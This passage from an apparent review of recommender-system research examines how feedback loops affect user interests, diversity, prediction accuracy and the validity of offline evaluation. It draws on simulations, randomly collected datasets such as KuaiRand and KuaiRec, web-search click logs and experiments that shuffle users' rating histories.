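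Their conditions concern an item that the system keeps showing forever. Weak degeneracy follows if there is a level above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Even an interest that usually drifts back to normal can meet this condition, because a long enough run of chance steps in one direction will eventually carry it any distance. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step is limited in size and that, far from the middle, the average step leads further away by at least some fixed amount. In a simpler version without chance, the next interest is (1 + k) times the current one plus a constant. Interest diverges if k is above 0 and settles if k is between −2 and 0, so the outcome depends primarily on how the person reacts to repetition.

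Jiang and colleagues then simulated one user who received five recommendations from 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. Clicking an item moved her interest in it one step in one direction, and ignoring it moved her interest one step in the other. Her interests degenerated faster with a recommender that was given her exact current interests than with two standard learning methods. Even random recommendations led to degeneration, though most slowly. Since exact information about her interests sped up the process, this kind of degeneration is not a failure to generalise.

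Adding new items to the catalogue can stop degeneration. It stopped under random recommendations, and under a learning method that always tries unseen items first, when the catalogue grew with the square root of time. Under Thompson sampling, it stopped only when the catalogue grew in proportion to time, and under the recommender with perfect knowledge it never stopped. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, so applying these results to real people requires a good proxy for those interests.

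### Less diversity

Simulations of whole populations measure up to three outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Diversity is the variety in what one person or the whole population consumes. Accuracy is how well the model predicts people's responses, and user benefit is how much people value what they get. Only accuracy is directly relevant to generalisation, because a system can narrow what people see and still predict their responses correctly.

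*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user consumed one item that was new to her. She chose by multiplying her own estimate of each item's value by n^−0.8, where n was its place on the recommendation list, so she preferred the tenth item to the first only if she valued it more than six times as highly. Chaney and colleagues measured how much each user's history overlapped with her nearest neighbour's, then subtracted the overlap under a recommender that knew everyone's true tastes. When the recommenders were trained only once, the excess overlap was small and soon disappeared. When they were retrained in each of 90 rounds, it kept growing for all four standard types, but not for random recommendations. The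 result also held when list position affected users' choices in other ways.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations with three recommenders, starting from about a million real film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In each round, the recommenders made lists, simulated users accepted films from them, and the system added those films to the users' profiles with an estimated rating. All three recommenders shifted towards more popular films and covered less of the catalogue. Men's and women's genre profiles became more alike, and those of women, who made up 28% of users, changed more.

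Much of this follows from the design. The simulated users accept films based only on their place in the list, so their profiles must drift towards whatever the system recommends. Mansoury and colleagues acknowledge that the users' recorded tastes change without any change in their real tastes. Women also start with fewer ratings than men, an average of 144 against 174, so each added film changes their profiles more, which alone would produce some of the gap. An accompanying formal argument that popularity keeps rising assumes that recommended items are always more popular than those in the data behind them, which is most of the conclusion.

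*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) builds a more realistic loop from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The paradox is an earlier finding that recommenders broaden each person's consumption while concentrating the population's consumption on fewer items. The researchers retrained eight recommenders every month for two simulated years. They varied the adoption rate from 0 to 1, where the adoption rate is the probability that a user picks from the recommended list instead of choosing for herself.

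At the end of the two years, higher adoption was associated with more even individual consumption, clearly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. The effect on the population depended on the dataset and the algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for almost all sales. On Amazon, it rose from 0.71 without adoption to 0.95 with full adoption for the SpectralCF recommender, while the changes on Last.fm were small. Full adoption more than doubled the overlap between Amazon customers for three recommenders, but the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. More even individual consumption does not necessarily mean exploration, since Last.fm users with SpectralCF mainly spread their listening more evenly over artists they already knew.

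Over time, however, each person's consumption became less even at every adoption rate. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the feedback loop, but the rates they tested include zero, at which no simulated user follows a recommendation. The decline at that rate must come from the users' assumed habits or from the measure of evenness. Users who choose for themselves draw 80% of their options from items that are already popular or that they have consumed before, which could also account for part of the decline at other rates.

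The differences between algorithms also depend a good deal on how much of the catalogue each one recommended at the start. SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR concentrated Amazon demand most steeply as adoption rose. In tests before the simulation, they recommended only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the catalogue respectively, while each of the other five covered at least 39%. BPR was still the third most accurate of the eight by ranking score, so a recommender can be accurate even if it covers little of the catalogue.

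Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022) argue in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* that the feedback loop does not always cause users to become more alike. Chaney and colleagues had compared ordinary recommenders with one that recommended random items, which changes both the training data and what people see. Krauth and colleagues added a recommender that trains on random items but still recommends what it expects users to like. In their version of Chaney's simulation, this recommender made users more alike than the ordinary one did, so the loop was not the cause there. In a second simulation, fitted to MovieLens ratings, the loop did make users more alike. They suggest that a model's built-in assumptions and the amount of data can matter more than feedback.

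### Lower accuracy

Krauth and colleagues also ran a policy-shift test, measuring accuracy on randomly chosen pairs of users and items. In both of their worlds, a model trained on responses to its own recommendations predicted ratings less accurately than one trained on random items. Some of the difference may arise because random sampling in effect supplied more data points.

Their remedy, the causal adjustment for feedback loops, applies inverse propensity weighting round by round. The propensity is the probability that the recommender in use at the time would recommend a given item to a given user, which the system can calculate because it made the choice itself. If the system never repeats a recommendation, an item's probability drops to zero once the user has seen it, and the adjustment then reuses the earlier record. The proof that this works on average assumes that every user-item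 pair has some chance of appearing in at least one round, and that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others in the same round. It also assumes that a user's response to an item stays the same over time, which excludes the changing interests that Jiang and colleagues study.

The adjustment improved accuracy in both worlds. In a separate benchmark with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, each user had 20 ratings for training and 20 random ones for testing. The adjustment lowered the mean squared error by 9%, from 2.001 to 1.818, while the best earlier correction reached 1.896. But the benchmark's conditions were favourable to the adjustment. It used a fixed scoring rule instead of a retrained model, and the rule made each of a user's top 100 items only ten times as likely to be picked as any other item, so nearly half of the picks came from outside the top 100. A system that shows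 only its top-ranked items would leave much less data to re-weight.

Another remedy is to recommend some items at random. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. Users had fixed tastes but also chose some items regardless of taste. The model began with responses for 0.1% of all user-item pairs, offered each user one new item per round and was retrained after every round. When it always offered the item with the highest predicted appeal, the same item could become popular in one run and unpopular in another. The reason is easiest to see in the simplest version of such a model, which gives each item a single score. All users then get the same top item, and the few initial responses determine which item that is.

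Mixing in random items made popularity more consistent between runs and brought it closer to the items' true appeal. It also cut prediction error to a small fraction of what it had been, almost as low as with entirely random recommendations. Random items still lowered the model's error when Burghardt and Lerman let the choices unrelated to taste vary by user and item. Since tastes never change in this simulation, the model is less accurate without random items because of what it failed to sample.

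In *EchoTrace*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) studied recommenders that use language models over five retraining periods, using data from MovieLens, Amazon's bookshop and the review site Yelp. In their main setting, the system counted every recommended item as consumed. They measured recall, the share of the items a user really consumed that the system recommended. On MovieLens, a recommender that directly generates film titles lost up to 6.19% of its recall between the first and last periods. When half of the new records were items that users had really consumed, its recall rose by 23.74%.

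Park and colleagues conclude that real choices can partly anchor the loop. That is plausible, but the second setting also supplies fresh, genuine data. They tested only these two mixtures, so the rise doesn't measure how much harm the recommended half did. The test records also come from the original platforms, whose systems influenced what people consumed, so this is not a clean test of a policy shift.

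The model's attention pattern also suggests that it was relying on its own output. For 86% to 92% of users in the main setting, the history item the model attended to most was an earlier recommendation, compared with 45% to 65% in the mixed setting. The recommender ran on OPT-6.7B, a small language model from 2022, and newer models might behave differently. Park and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B only for generating content such as user profiles, where biases and invented attributes reappeared.

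### Lower user benefit

Two of the seven simulations measured something close to user benefit.

| Simulation | How simulated users respond | Diversity | Accuracy | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | By interests that each response changes | Yes | No | No |
| Chaney and colleagues | By fixed taste and place on the list | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mansoury and colleagues | By place on the list alone | Yes | No | No |
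| Burghardt and Lerman | By fixed taste and chance | Yes | Yes | Items chosen |
| Krauth and colleagues | By fixed taste | Yes | Yes, on random pairs | No |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | By the recommended list or their own habits | Yes | Only at the start | No |
| Park and colleagues | By accepting all recommendations, or half | Yes | Yes, on platform records | No |

Chaney and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining made users more alike without making them better off. Their evidence of harm is that users who got less value from the system also overlapped more with their nearest neighbours. This compares different users, and someone with rare tastes might get less value and overlap more even if neither caused the other. However, in a preliminary test, re-weighting the training data increased the value users got and reduced the overlap, which suggests that the retraining loop did harm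 users.

Burghardt and Lerman counted how many of the offered items users chose. At any given time, only a recommender that knew the true probabilities had a higher count than one that mixed in random items. The gain from better predictions outweighed the loss from offering random items, though the advantage became very slight when the choices unrelated to taste varied between users and items. But every user in this simulation eventually receives all 200 items, so a better strategy only means that users receive the good ones sooner. In a catalogue of millions, a user would never see most of the items, and with a poor model she might never see some of the good ones.

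## Comparisons with randomly or densely collected data

Simulated users follow rules that a researcher wrote, so real people can provide a stricter check if some of their responses were collected outside the old system's control. A policy-shift test on such data is the most direct way to find out whether a model has learned the logging policy's effects, because those effects can no longer raise its score. Analysts can also use such data to check averages calculated from ordinary logs.

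### Sources of comparison data

One way to get such data is to show people random items. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou inserted random videos into people's feeds for just over two weeks without telling them. The released log has 1,186,059 of these insertions, covering 27,285 users who each saw at least ten and about 43 on average. Some earlier random logs are larger, but they cover at most 652 items each and don't identify users. The Yahoo study of randomly chosen songs does identify users, but it collected only 54,000 ratings.

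Another way is to record nearly every user's response to nearly every item. In *KuaiRec*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) built a 99.6% full table of 1,411 Kuaishou users and 3,327 videos. They picked users and videos so that as many pairs as possible already had a viewing record, and the app then inserted the missing videos into the users' feeds over 15 days. Because each user has seen almost all of these videos, the old system has no influence over which ones she has seen, but it did influence which users and videos got into the table. Gao and colleagues admit that this brings in popularity bias.

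To check how much data a test needs, they also hid parts of the table and compared several recommenders on the rest. The recommenders' ranking changed when the remaining records favoured popular videos or videos that users liked. It also changed with the number of records left, even when records were hidden at random. A test on random data may therefore be unreliable if there is too little of it. KuaiRand's 43 random insertions per user cover less than 1% of its pool of 7,583 videos.

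Researchers can also ask people directly which items interest them. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, recruited users of the film-rating site MovieLens and produced recommendations for them with 22 set-ups. They pooled the lists, and 51 users judged an average of 670 films each, at about 20 seconds per film. For each film, participants saw a poster, a plot summary and details such as the cast, and said how much they wanted to watch it. Their answers measure interest, which may differ from how much they would enjoy the film.

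Search companies often pay experts to grade how relevant a document is to a query. The grades don't depend on where the document appeared in the search results, but an expert may want something different from the person who typed the query.

### Early comparisons

*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applied inverse propensity weighting to recommender ratings and introduced a small dataset called Coat. 290 people in a simulated online shop each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 picked at random. Coat and the Yahoo songs data became the standard datasets for comparing tests on ratings from the same log as the training data with tests on ratings of random items.

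Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, ranked 104 models on a same-log test and a random test and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On Yahoo, tau was 0.62, so the tests put about 81% of pairs in the same order. On Coat, it was 0.20, or about 60% of pairs.

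The same-log test favoured a model called BPR overall, while the random test slightly favoured a matrix factorisation model, which describes each user and song by a short list of numbers. A few heavily exposed items caused much of this disagreement. Five of Yahoo's 1,000 songs supplied 8% of the ratings in the same-log test. On those five songs, BPR scored 0.622 and matrix factorisation scored 0.330. On the other 995, matrix factorisation scored higher, with 0.250 to BPR's 0.218.

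Leaving out the five songs raised tau from 0.62 to 0.72, and leaving out five coats raised it from 0.20 to 0.51. But when the score counted only the top five places on each list, leaving out the songs lowered tau on Yahoo from 0.60 to 0.41. Inverse propensity weighting made no significant difference on either dataset, though Jadidinejad and colleagues had to estimate the propensities from the items' popularity.

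The same researchers reversed the procedure in Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), *Using Exploration to Alleviate Closed Loop Effects in Recommender Systems*. They took a log of news articles that Yahoo had shown at random and kept only the records where the random article matched the one a given recommender would have picked. They then trained and tested new models on the remaining records, which are roughly the log that this recommender would have produced with real readers.

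On the random log, BPR scored 0.222 and a similar model, WARP, scored 0.240. On a log shaped by BPR, they scored 0.852 and 0.839. The confidence intervals overlap, so the models may have swapped ranks by chance, but chance does not explain the nearly fourfold rise in both scores. A recommender that keeps choosing the same few articles leaves a log in which the next click is easy to predict. A high same-log score may therefore reflect the old policy's narrowness more than the new model's quality.

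### Wrong levels, mostly right order

A log can give a wrong estimate of the level of a response, such as how much of a video people watch, or of the order of the options, such as which kind of video they watch most. *When Category Means Move*, an audit by Zhang and colleagues, separates these two errors. It compares KuaiRand's ordinary log with the random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos, which fall into 38 categories. It uses the watch ratio, which is the fraction of a video's length that the user played, capped at 1.

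The average watch ratio was 0.336 when the recommender chose the video and 0.133 when the video was chosen at random. Using the ordinary log to estimate how much of a random video people watch would therefore give a figure 2.5 times too high. But the categories ranked similarly in both logs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the same order), and seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same.

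Both results are possible because most of the error is common to all categories. The ordinary log's category averages were off by 0.194 on average. Subtracting one constant from all 38 would have reduced this to 0.049 without changing their order. The categories probably share this error because the recommender gives cooking videos to people who like cooking and football videos to people who like football, which raises the watch ratio of both.

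The audit's breakdown of the error fits this explanation. About 73% of the average gap arose because the same videos got higher watch ratios in the ordinary log, and 27% because the recommender showed some videos in a category more than others. With the common shift removed, each source accounted for about half of the rest. Zhang and colleagues warn that the difference within videos could also reflect the time of day, the place in the feed or the user's mood, since random insertions and ordinary recommendations didn't occur at matched moments.

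Some users watch more of everything. A simple adjustment for this subtracts each user's own average from their records, then adds back the overall average from the random insertions. It reduced the error in the category averages by 80%, to 0.039, but subtracting a single constant would already have removed 75%. The rank correlation rose only from 0.783 to 0.789, well within sampling error. The adjustment cannot correct for the recommender's choice of videos within a category, or for its tendency to show users the categories they prefer.

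Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the random and ordinary logs for each category from 22 to 30 April 2022, then used those gaps to correct the ordinary log from 1 to 8 May. The average error fell from 0.185 to 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they applied a single correction to every category. This is good evidence that a little random data can correct an average for at least a week, but a platform with no random data cannot use the method.

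The ranking of categories was much less consistent for clicks and long views than for the watch ratio. The rank correlation was 0.44 for clicks and 0.47 for long views, and adjusting for users lowered the correlation for clicks to 0.39. With the common shift removed, the errors were about as large for these measures as for the watch ratio. Presumably the categories differ less in clicks and long views, so errors of the same size change the ranking more.

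The audit provides less evidence about individual predictions. Each category average pools many views, which hides errors about single videos and users. The audit also excludes about half of the users in the ordinary log, because they had seen fewer than five categories. A model that had learned a user's preferences well could predict that she would skip most random videos, so its predictions would not necessarily be 2.5 times too high.

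Zhang and colleagues also simulated logs with known true values, including one with weak overlap. Even with exactly known propensities, weighting left an error of 0.052 after the common shift was removed, while a version of the adjustment for users left 0.021. With five times as many views per user, the error from weighting fell to 0.026. The weights were correct, but a few records had too much of the total weight, which is the variance problem described earlier.

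### Choosing between recommenders

Companies and researchers use same-log tests mainly to decide which model is best. An error that shifts all models' scores equally is harmless for that purpose, but the test has to rank the models correctly. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked whether same-log tests do so. They trained 45 models, most of them in several versions, and ranked them with ordinary same-log tests. They then trained the models on the full log and ranked them again using the MovieLens judgments or the KuaiRec table.

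The 27 designs for the same-log test varied the length of the list, the rating that counted as a success, and the films a model had to choose from. These films were either all those the user had not rated, 1,000 random ones, or 1,000 random ones weighted towards popular films.

On MovieLens, the most practical target was a list of ten films that the judges were very interested in watching. The best same-log design reached a tau of 0.29 for this target, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.41. At 0.29, the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The highest tau for any target was 0.43, for lists of 100 films, in a test that let models choose from all films. The popularity-weighted choice of films gave the best result for short lists but reached only 0.18 for lists of 100. An analyst therefore can't rely on one design for every purpose.

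The disagreement mattered most at the top of the rankings. Two versions of BiasedSVD, which learns from the ratings themselves, did best on the judgments, scoring 0.323 and 0.277. They came 40th and 38th in the same-log test that agreed best with the judgments on short lists, and no same-log design placed either above 22nd. A version of fsSLIM, which learns from which films people rated highly enough to count, came first in that test but scored 0.242 on the judgments, a quarter below the best.

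The likely cause is that the tests define success differently. In a same-log test, a recommended film counts only if the user later watched and rated it on the site. BiasedSVD recommends films it predicts the user would rate highly, whether or not the user is likely to come across them. A good but obscure film therefore gets no credit in the same-log test, while a judge who reads its summary can say she wants to see it.

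Smucker and Chamani also found that a recommender's rank can depend on the test. One that lists the films with the most ratings came in the middle of their 22 set-ups in a same-log test, but near the bottom when participants judged the films. The participants' experience may explain some of this fall. They had rated 1,425 films on average, compared with 191 for a sample of other users. Such experienced users have probably rated most of the popular films they want to see, so the popular films left to recommend may be ones they have already decided against.

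The exact figures for MovieLens deserve little weight because they come from only 51 judges, all of them keen enough to assess hundreds of films. The pools also contain only films that at least one of the 22 set-ups suggested, so a new model would normally get no credit for recommending a good film outside them. Parajuli and colleagues suspect that the pools favour popular films and so make the two rankings look more alike than they should, which would mean that the tau of 0.29 is too high.

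On KuaiRec, the rankings disagreed more often than they agreed in every design Parajuli and colleagues used. This table gives tau between the rankings from same-log tests with lists of 20 videos and those from tests on the nearly full user-video matrix with lists of ten. The graded tests give a video more credit the more of it the user watched.

| Videos to choose from | Success in the same-log test | Full-table test: watched at least 85% | Full-table test: watched twice | Full-table test: graded |
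|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Watched at least 85% | −0.37 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| All | Watched twice | −0.17 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| All | Graded | −0.37 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| 1,000 random | Watched at least 85% | −0.43 | −0.52 | −0.55 |
| 1,000 random | Watched twice | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 random | Graded | −0.46 | −0.55 | −0.58 |
| 1,000 weighted by popularity | Watched at least 85% | −0.43 | −0.49 | −0.52 |
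| 1,000 weighted by popularity | Watched twice | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.22 |
| 1,000 weighted by popularity | Graded | −0.46 | −0.51 | −0.54 |

Across all designs and targets, tau ranged from −0.17 to −0.59. At −0.59, choosing the worse performer on the same-log test would be right about 80% of the time.

This result does not show that same-log tests usually rank models in reverse order. Parajuli and colleagues point out that watch ratios are not really ratings, although some of the models treated them as ratings, and that they could not split this data by time. The way Gao and colleagues built KuaiRec may also have affected the result. To keep training and test data apart, they removed every user-video pair in the nearly full table from the larger training log. The log therefore has no record of any of the 3,327 test videos for the 1,411 test users. A model that learns which videos each user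 tends to come across could learn to rank these videos last for those users, and the same-log test would raise its score for doing so.

Doing well on the full-table test may not require much knowledge of personal taste either. A model called Bias, which gives every user the same ranking of videos based on an adjusted average watch ratio, scored 0.654 for videos watched twice, against 0.672 for the best model. KuaiRec shows that ranking models on data from the same log they were trained on can give badly wrong results, but it is a poor guide to how wrong such rankings usually are.

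### Clicks and expert labels in web search

The Chinese search engine Baidu has released a log of more than 1.2 billion search sessions, together with expert grades from 0 to 4 for documents on about 7,000 queries. It is the largest public dataset for testing whether corrections for position bias work outside simulations. Zou and colleagues, who released the data in 2022, found that four standard corrections were no better overall than a model trained on uncorrected clicks. But those experiments were flawed, since documents in random order would have scored higher than any of the models.

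In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with better features and careful tuning. They scored each ranking by adding up credit for the grades of its top ten documents, with more weight for higher places. Random order scored 6.69. With features from a language model that they trained themselves, a plain click model scored 7.55, a two-tower model 7.64 and inverse propensity weighting 7.44. Only inverse propensity weighting differed from the plain model by a statistically significant amount. Training the plain model to compare documents with each other, without any correction, raised its score to 8.23. Changing the training objective therefore changed the score several times as much as either correction did.

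The corrections improved click prediction. On held-out clicks, the two-tower model lowered the prediction error from 0.221 to 0.213 with these features and from 0.247 to 0.228 with simpler ones based on matching words. But these clicks come from the same log as the training data, so a model that uses position will predict them better even if its relevance estimates haven't improved.

BM25, an old formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words and how rare those words are, reached 9.54. It beat every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score among their inputs. Training on clicks led these models to rank documents worse than they would have by using that score alone.

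Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Four methods of estimating position bias all found a similar, strong effect, so the bias is real, and Hager and colleagues think a lack of identifiability is unlikely. The training and test data also differ in ways unrelated to position. The click log holds only the top ten results for each query, while the graded documents come from the top 1,000 candidates, and only 12.7% of the graded queries occur in the training data. Much of the test therefore involves telling good documents from poor ones that the click models were not trained on, and correcting for position cannot supply the missing records. Matching words may be enough for this task.

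Experts and searchers may also disagree about what is relevant. De Haan trained a model on some of the expert grades and tested it on the rest. It scored 10.95, compared with 7.62 for a two-tower model trained on clicks, so the features evidently contained the information needed to match the experts' judgements. However, the expert-trained model learned from the same graders and the same mix of documents as the test, so biased clicks don't account for the whole gap.

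De Haan's results also bear on the dispute over why two-tower models do worse when the logging policy is good. A model trained to reproduce Baidu's original order from the documents' features did so accurately, and it ranked graded documents better than chance. Position and relevance are therefore probably linked in this log, as the confounding explanation requires. But two remedies for confounding lowered the two-tower model's score, to 7.49 and 7.43, and the model did no worse on queries that the old system had ranked well. Confounding therefore doesn't seem to be the main problem here. The Baidu studies don't show whether misspecification is the main problem, because many other things changed between training and test.

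### Training on random data

Models can also be trained on random data. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that inserts a random video at a random position in a small share of feeds. KuaiRand's insertions ended after about two weeks, but these run permanently, so the model can keep learning from them as tastes and videos change.

The difficulty is that the random stream is tiny compared with the ordinary log. ConAlign therefore trains two linked networks. The ordinary network learns from the ordinary log. The other learns from the random stream, but it also receives the ordinary network's internal description of the user and video, so it doesn't have to start from nothing. The live system ranks by the second network. In training, this network minimises

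loss on random data + λ × distance from the ordinary network's internal description

The distance counts only for records that the ordinary network predicts better, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ keeps the second network closer to the ordinary one.

Zhang and colleagues tested variants of this design on the Yahoo songs. Each score below is the probability that a model ranks a song the user liked above one the user didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5.

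| Training | Test on songs users chose | Test on random songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log only | 0.657 | 0.646 |
| Random data added, no distance term | 0.629 | 0.683 |
| Distance term on every record | 0.653 | 0.672 |
| Distance term only where the ordinary network does better | 0.654 | 0.684 |

Of the four models, the one trained only on the ordinary log performed best on songs that users chose and worst on random songs. An analyst who tested only on data from that log would have picked it. Raising λ improved predictions for chosen songs but worsened them for random songs. The full version of ConAlign lost little performance on either kind of song, but it did not remove the trade-off.

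ConAlign was trained on half of Yahoo's random ratings, so the random test no longer measures how it handles a change in collection policy. Its advantage on that test shows the value of training on random ratings, but does not mean that the method can learn the same things from ordinary logs.

Methods that try to correct for biased data had mixed results in the same comparison. On Coat, inverse propensity weighting raised the plain model's score on random items from 0.665 to 0.674, and a doubly robust method raised it to 0.684. Neither helped on Yahoo. On KuaiRand, they lowered the plain model's score from 0.562 to 0.542 and 0.466 respectively, the latter worse than guessing, while ConAlign reached 0.637. Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the propensities, which is probably much harder for a video app with thousands of videos than for a shop with 300 coats. The KuaiRand results don't contradict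 the proofs behind these corrections, which assume correct propensities, but they do show how little assurance the proofs give when that assumption is doubtful.

Kuaishou also tested ConAlign live on 10% of its traffic. The number of daily users rose by 0.069%, and the number of categories in which a user showed a clear interest rose by 0.097%. Both gains are statistically significant but very small, and total watch time did not change significantly. Ranking accuracy on random KuaiRand videos had risen by 0.075, a large improvement for the field, but random videos are a negligible part of what people see in the app. A recommender mostly has to choose well among videos that already look promising, and accuracy on random videos is a poor measure of how well it does that.

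## Experiments that alter the training history

Even without random data, researchers can find out what a model depends on by changing its training data. They alter one feature of the history, such as how often each item appeared or the order of a user's responses, then retrain the model and repeat the test. If the results change, the model was using that feature. It is harder to explain why the feature helped, because most alterations destroy several kinds of information at once.

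### The same preferences under different exposure

An ideal experiment would change what users saw without changing their preferences. This requires simulated users, because the same people can't go through two different histories. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) simulated 500 users who each made up to 500 choices, each time picking one of four items. The catalogue had 500 items, 25 of which were randomly chosen for special treatment.

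In one pair of logs, the 25 items appeared as often as the other items in the first log and 1.9 times as often in the second. In another pair, they competed only with the most popular fifth of the catalogue in one log and only with the least popular fifth in the other. A model that has learned the users' preferences should give the 25 items the same average rank whichever log it learned from.

This experiment used choice models, which predict what a user will pick from the options on display. Each option has a utility with a fixed part (how much the user likes it) and a random part. The distribution of the random part determines how much an option's probability of being picked falls when another option is added. For example, suppose three options have fixed utilities of 3, 1 and 2. When only the first two are displayed, two standard models, the multinomial logit and the exponomial, both predict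 that the user will pick the second option 11.9% of the time. Adding the third option lowers this to 9.0% in the multinomial logit but to 5.3% in the exponomial, which reduces the probability of weak options more.

Suppose real users follow the exponomial pattern and choose the first item from the set of three 70.2% of the time. An analyst who fits a multinomial logit to those choices will estimate the gap between the first two items as ln(70.2 / 5.3) ≈ 2.6 instead of the true value of 2, because they mistook strong competition for a weaker preference.

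Extra exposure moved the 25 items by less than one place on average in every model. Competition had larger effects, and this table gives the size of the shift in places:

| Random part of users' choices | Multinomial logit | Exponomial | Distribution learned from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the multinomial logit assumes | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| As the exponomial assumes | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| As neither assumes | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

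The last column shows a new model by Krause and Oosterhuis, which estimates the distribution instead of assuming one. It shifted least in every row. But models with the right assumption also shifted, by 1.3 and 2.0 places, so a wrong assumption can't be the only cause.

In a separate experiment, every set of four was random. All the choice models then ranked items almost perfectly, as did a simple model that ignored the competing options. That model's wrong assumption did not visibly harm the rankings until exposure became uneven. This matches what Hager and colleagues found for misspecified click models.

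A shift of six places in a catalogue of 500 is modest, but the conditions were favourable. The models had hundreds of choices per user and a full record of the alternatives, which many real logs lack. Krause and Oosterhuis excluded models that ignore the alternatives from the exposure experiment because earlier work had found them more vulnerable. The small effect of extra exposure is therefore weak evidence about the many recommenders that learn only from what people clicked.

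### Shuffling the ratings on MovieLens

A researcher using real logs cannot change what users were shown while holding their preferences fixed, but can rearrange their responses. MovieLens is well suited to this because its owners have described how it collects ratings.

A new user first divides some points among groups of films. The site uses these points to list films from a small pool of mostly famous titles, and the user must rate 15 before using the full system. She can then choose among four recommenders. The default one looks for films similar to those she has rated. Each time she submits ratings from a page, the site uses them to produce the next page. The ranking weights the recommender's prediction at 0.9 and the film's popularity over the past year at 0.1.

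Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*, studied 4.2 million ratings by 24,812 people who used this version of MovieLens between 2015 and 2018. About half of them (49.19%) gave all their ratings in a single day, and more than 85% finished within five days. People can't watch 100 films in a day, so users were mostly recalling films they had seen over many years. The order of the ratings is therefore poor evidence of the order in which they watched the films or how their tastes developed. It reflects the order in which the site showed them the films.

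Many recommenders nevertheless treat these ratings as a meaningful sequence. SASRec, a widely used neural network, predicts the next item in a user's history from the items before it. Fan and colleagues tested it on each user's final rating, counting a hit if that film was among the model's top ten. They shuffled the order of each user's training ratings, retrained the model and tested it on the same final ratings. SASRec's hit rate fell from 0.103 to 0.060. The hit rate of a version that also uses the time between ratings fell from 0.138 to 0.072, and that of a third sequence model, Caser, fell from 0.071 to 0.034.

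In another experiment, deleting each user's last 15 training ratings generally hurt performance more than deleting the first 15, especially for the sequence models. A recommender that lists popular films was the exception, because the first 15 ratings are mostly of famous films.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the sequence models do well largely because they have learned how MovieLens picks films. This is plausible because the films that users rated changed from stage to stage, while their tastes barely had time to change. Users' favourite genres stayed fairly stable, with nearly 90% of the first 15 films and more than 70% of the last 15 belonging to a user's three main genres. But in the 2018 data, the films rated in positions 1 to 15 and those in positions 16 to 30 overlapped by only 39%, measured as the films common to both stages divided by all the films in either.

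Shuffling can't prove that a model has learned the order in which the site shows films, because it destroys every kind of order, including the order that comes from users. One film may remind a user of another by the same director, or she may search for the rest of a series. A model that had learned these habits would also get worse after shuffling. The released data doesn't include the lists of films that users saw. With those lists, an analyst could check whether the model predicts which films the site showed or which of them the user went on to rate.

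### Shuffling other datasets

A large drop may not always mean that a model has learned the platform's recommender, because the size of the drop in other datasets doesn't neatly match how much a recommender controls the order. In *Does It Look Sequential?*, Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) trained SASRec on 15 datasets and then shuffled only the histories they gave it at test time. The hit rate fell by 59% on a large MovieLens dataset and by 90% on the music dataset 30Music, from 0.198 to 0.020, but by only 4% on the shopping dataset RetailRocket and 2% on reviews from Yelp. GRU4Rec, a different type of sequence model, gave a similar pattern on these four datasets.

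The drop on 30Music is probably due in large part to people playing albums and playlists in order, a user habit that might well continue if the recommender changed. The size of a drop therefore measures how much a model uses order, but not whether the order came from the user or the platform.

Klenitskiy and colleagues also counted short runs of items that recur in the same order. They kept a run if it occurred often enough and its last item followed the earlier ones at least 10% of the time. The MovieLens data had 46,727 such runs of three films, and about five remained after shuffling. Different users seem unlikely to recall the same three films in the same order unless the films form a series or the site listed them that way. These counts support Fan and colleagues' explanation more directly than a fall in accuracy does, but they don't separate the two sources.

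Shuffling only the test histories shows what the trained model relies on, but part of the drop in performance may come from giving the model histories unlike any it has seen. Retraining on shuffled histories lets the model learn to use whatever information remains. On MovieLens both methods gave large drops, so unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

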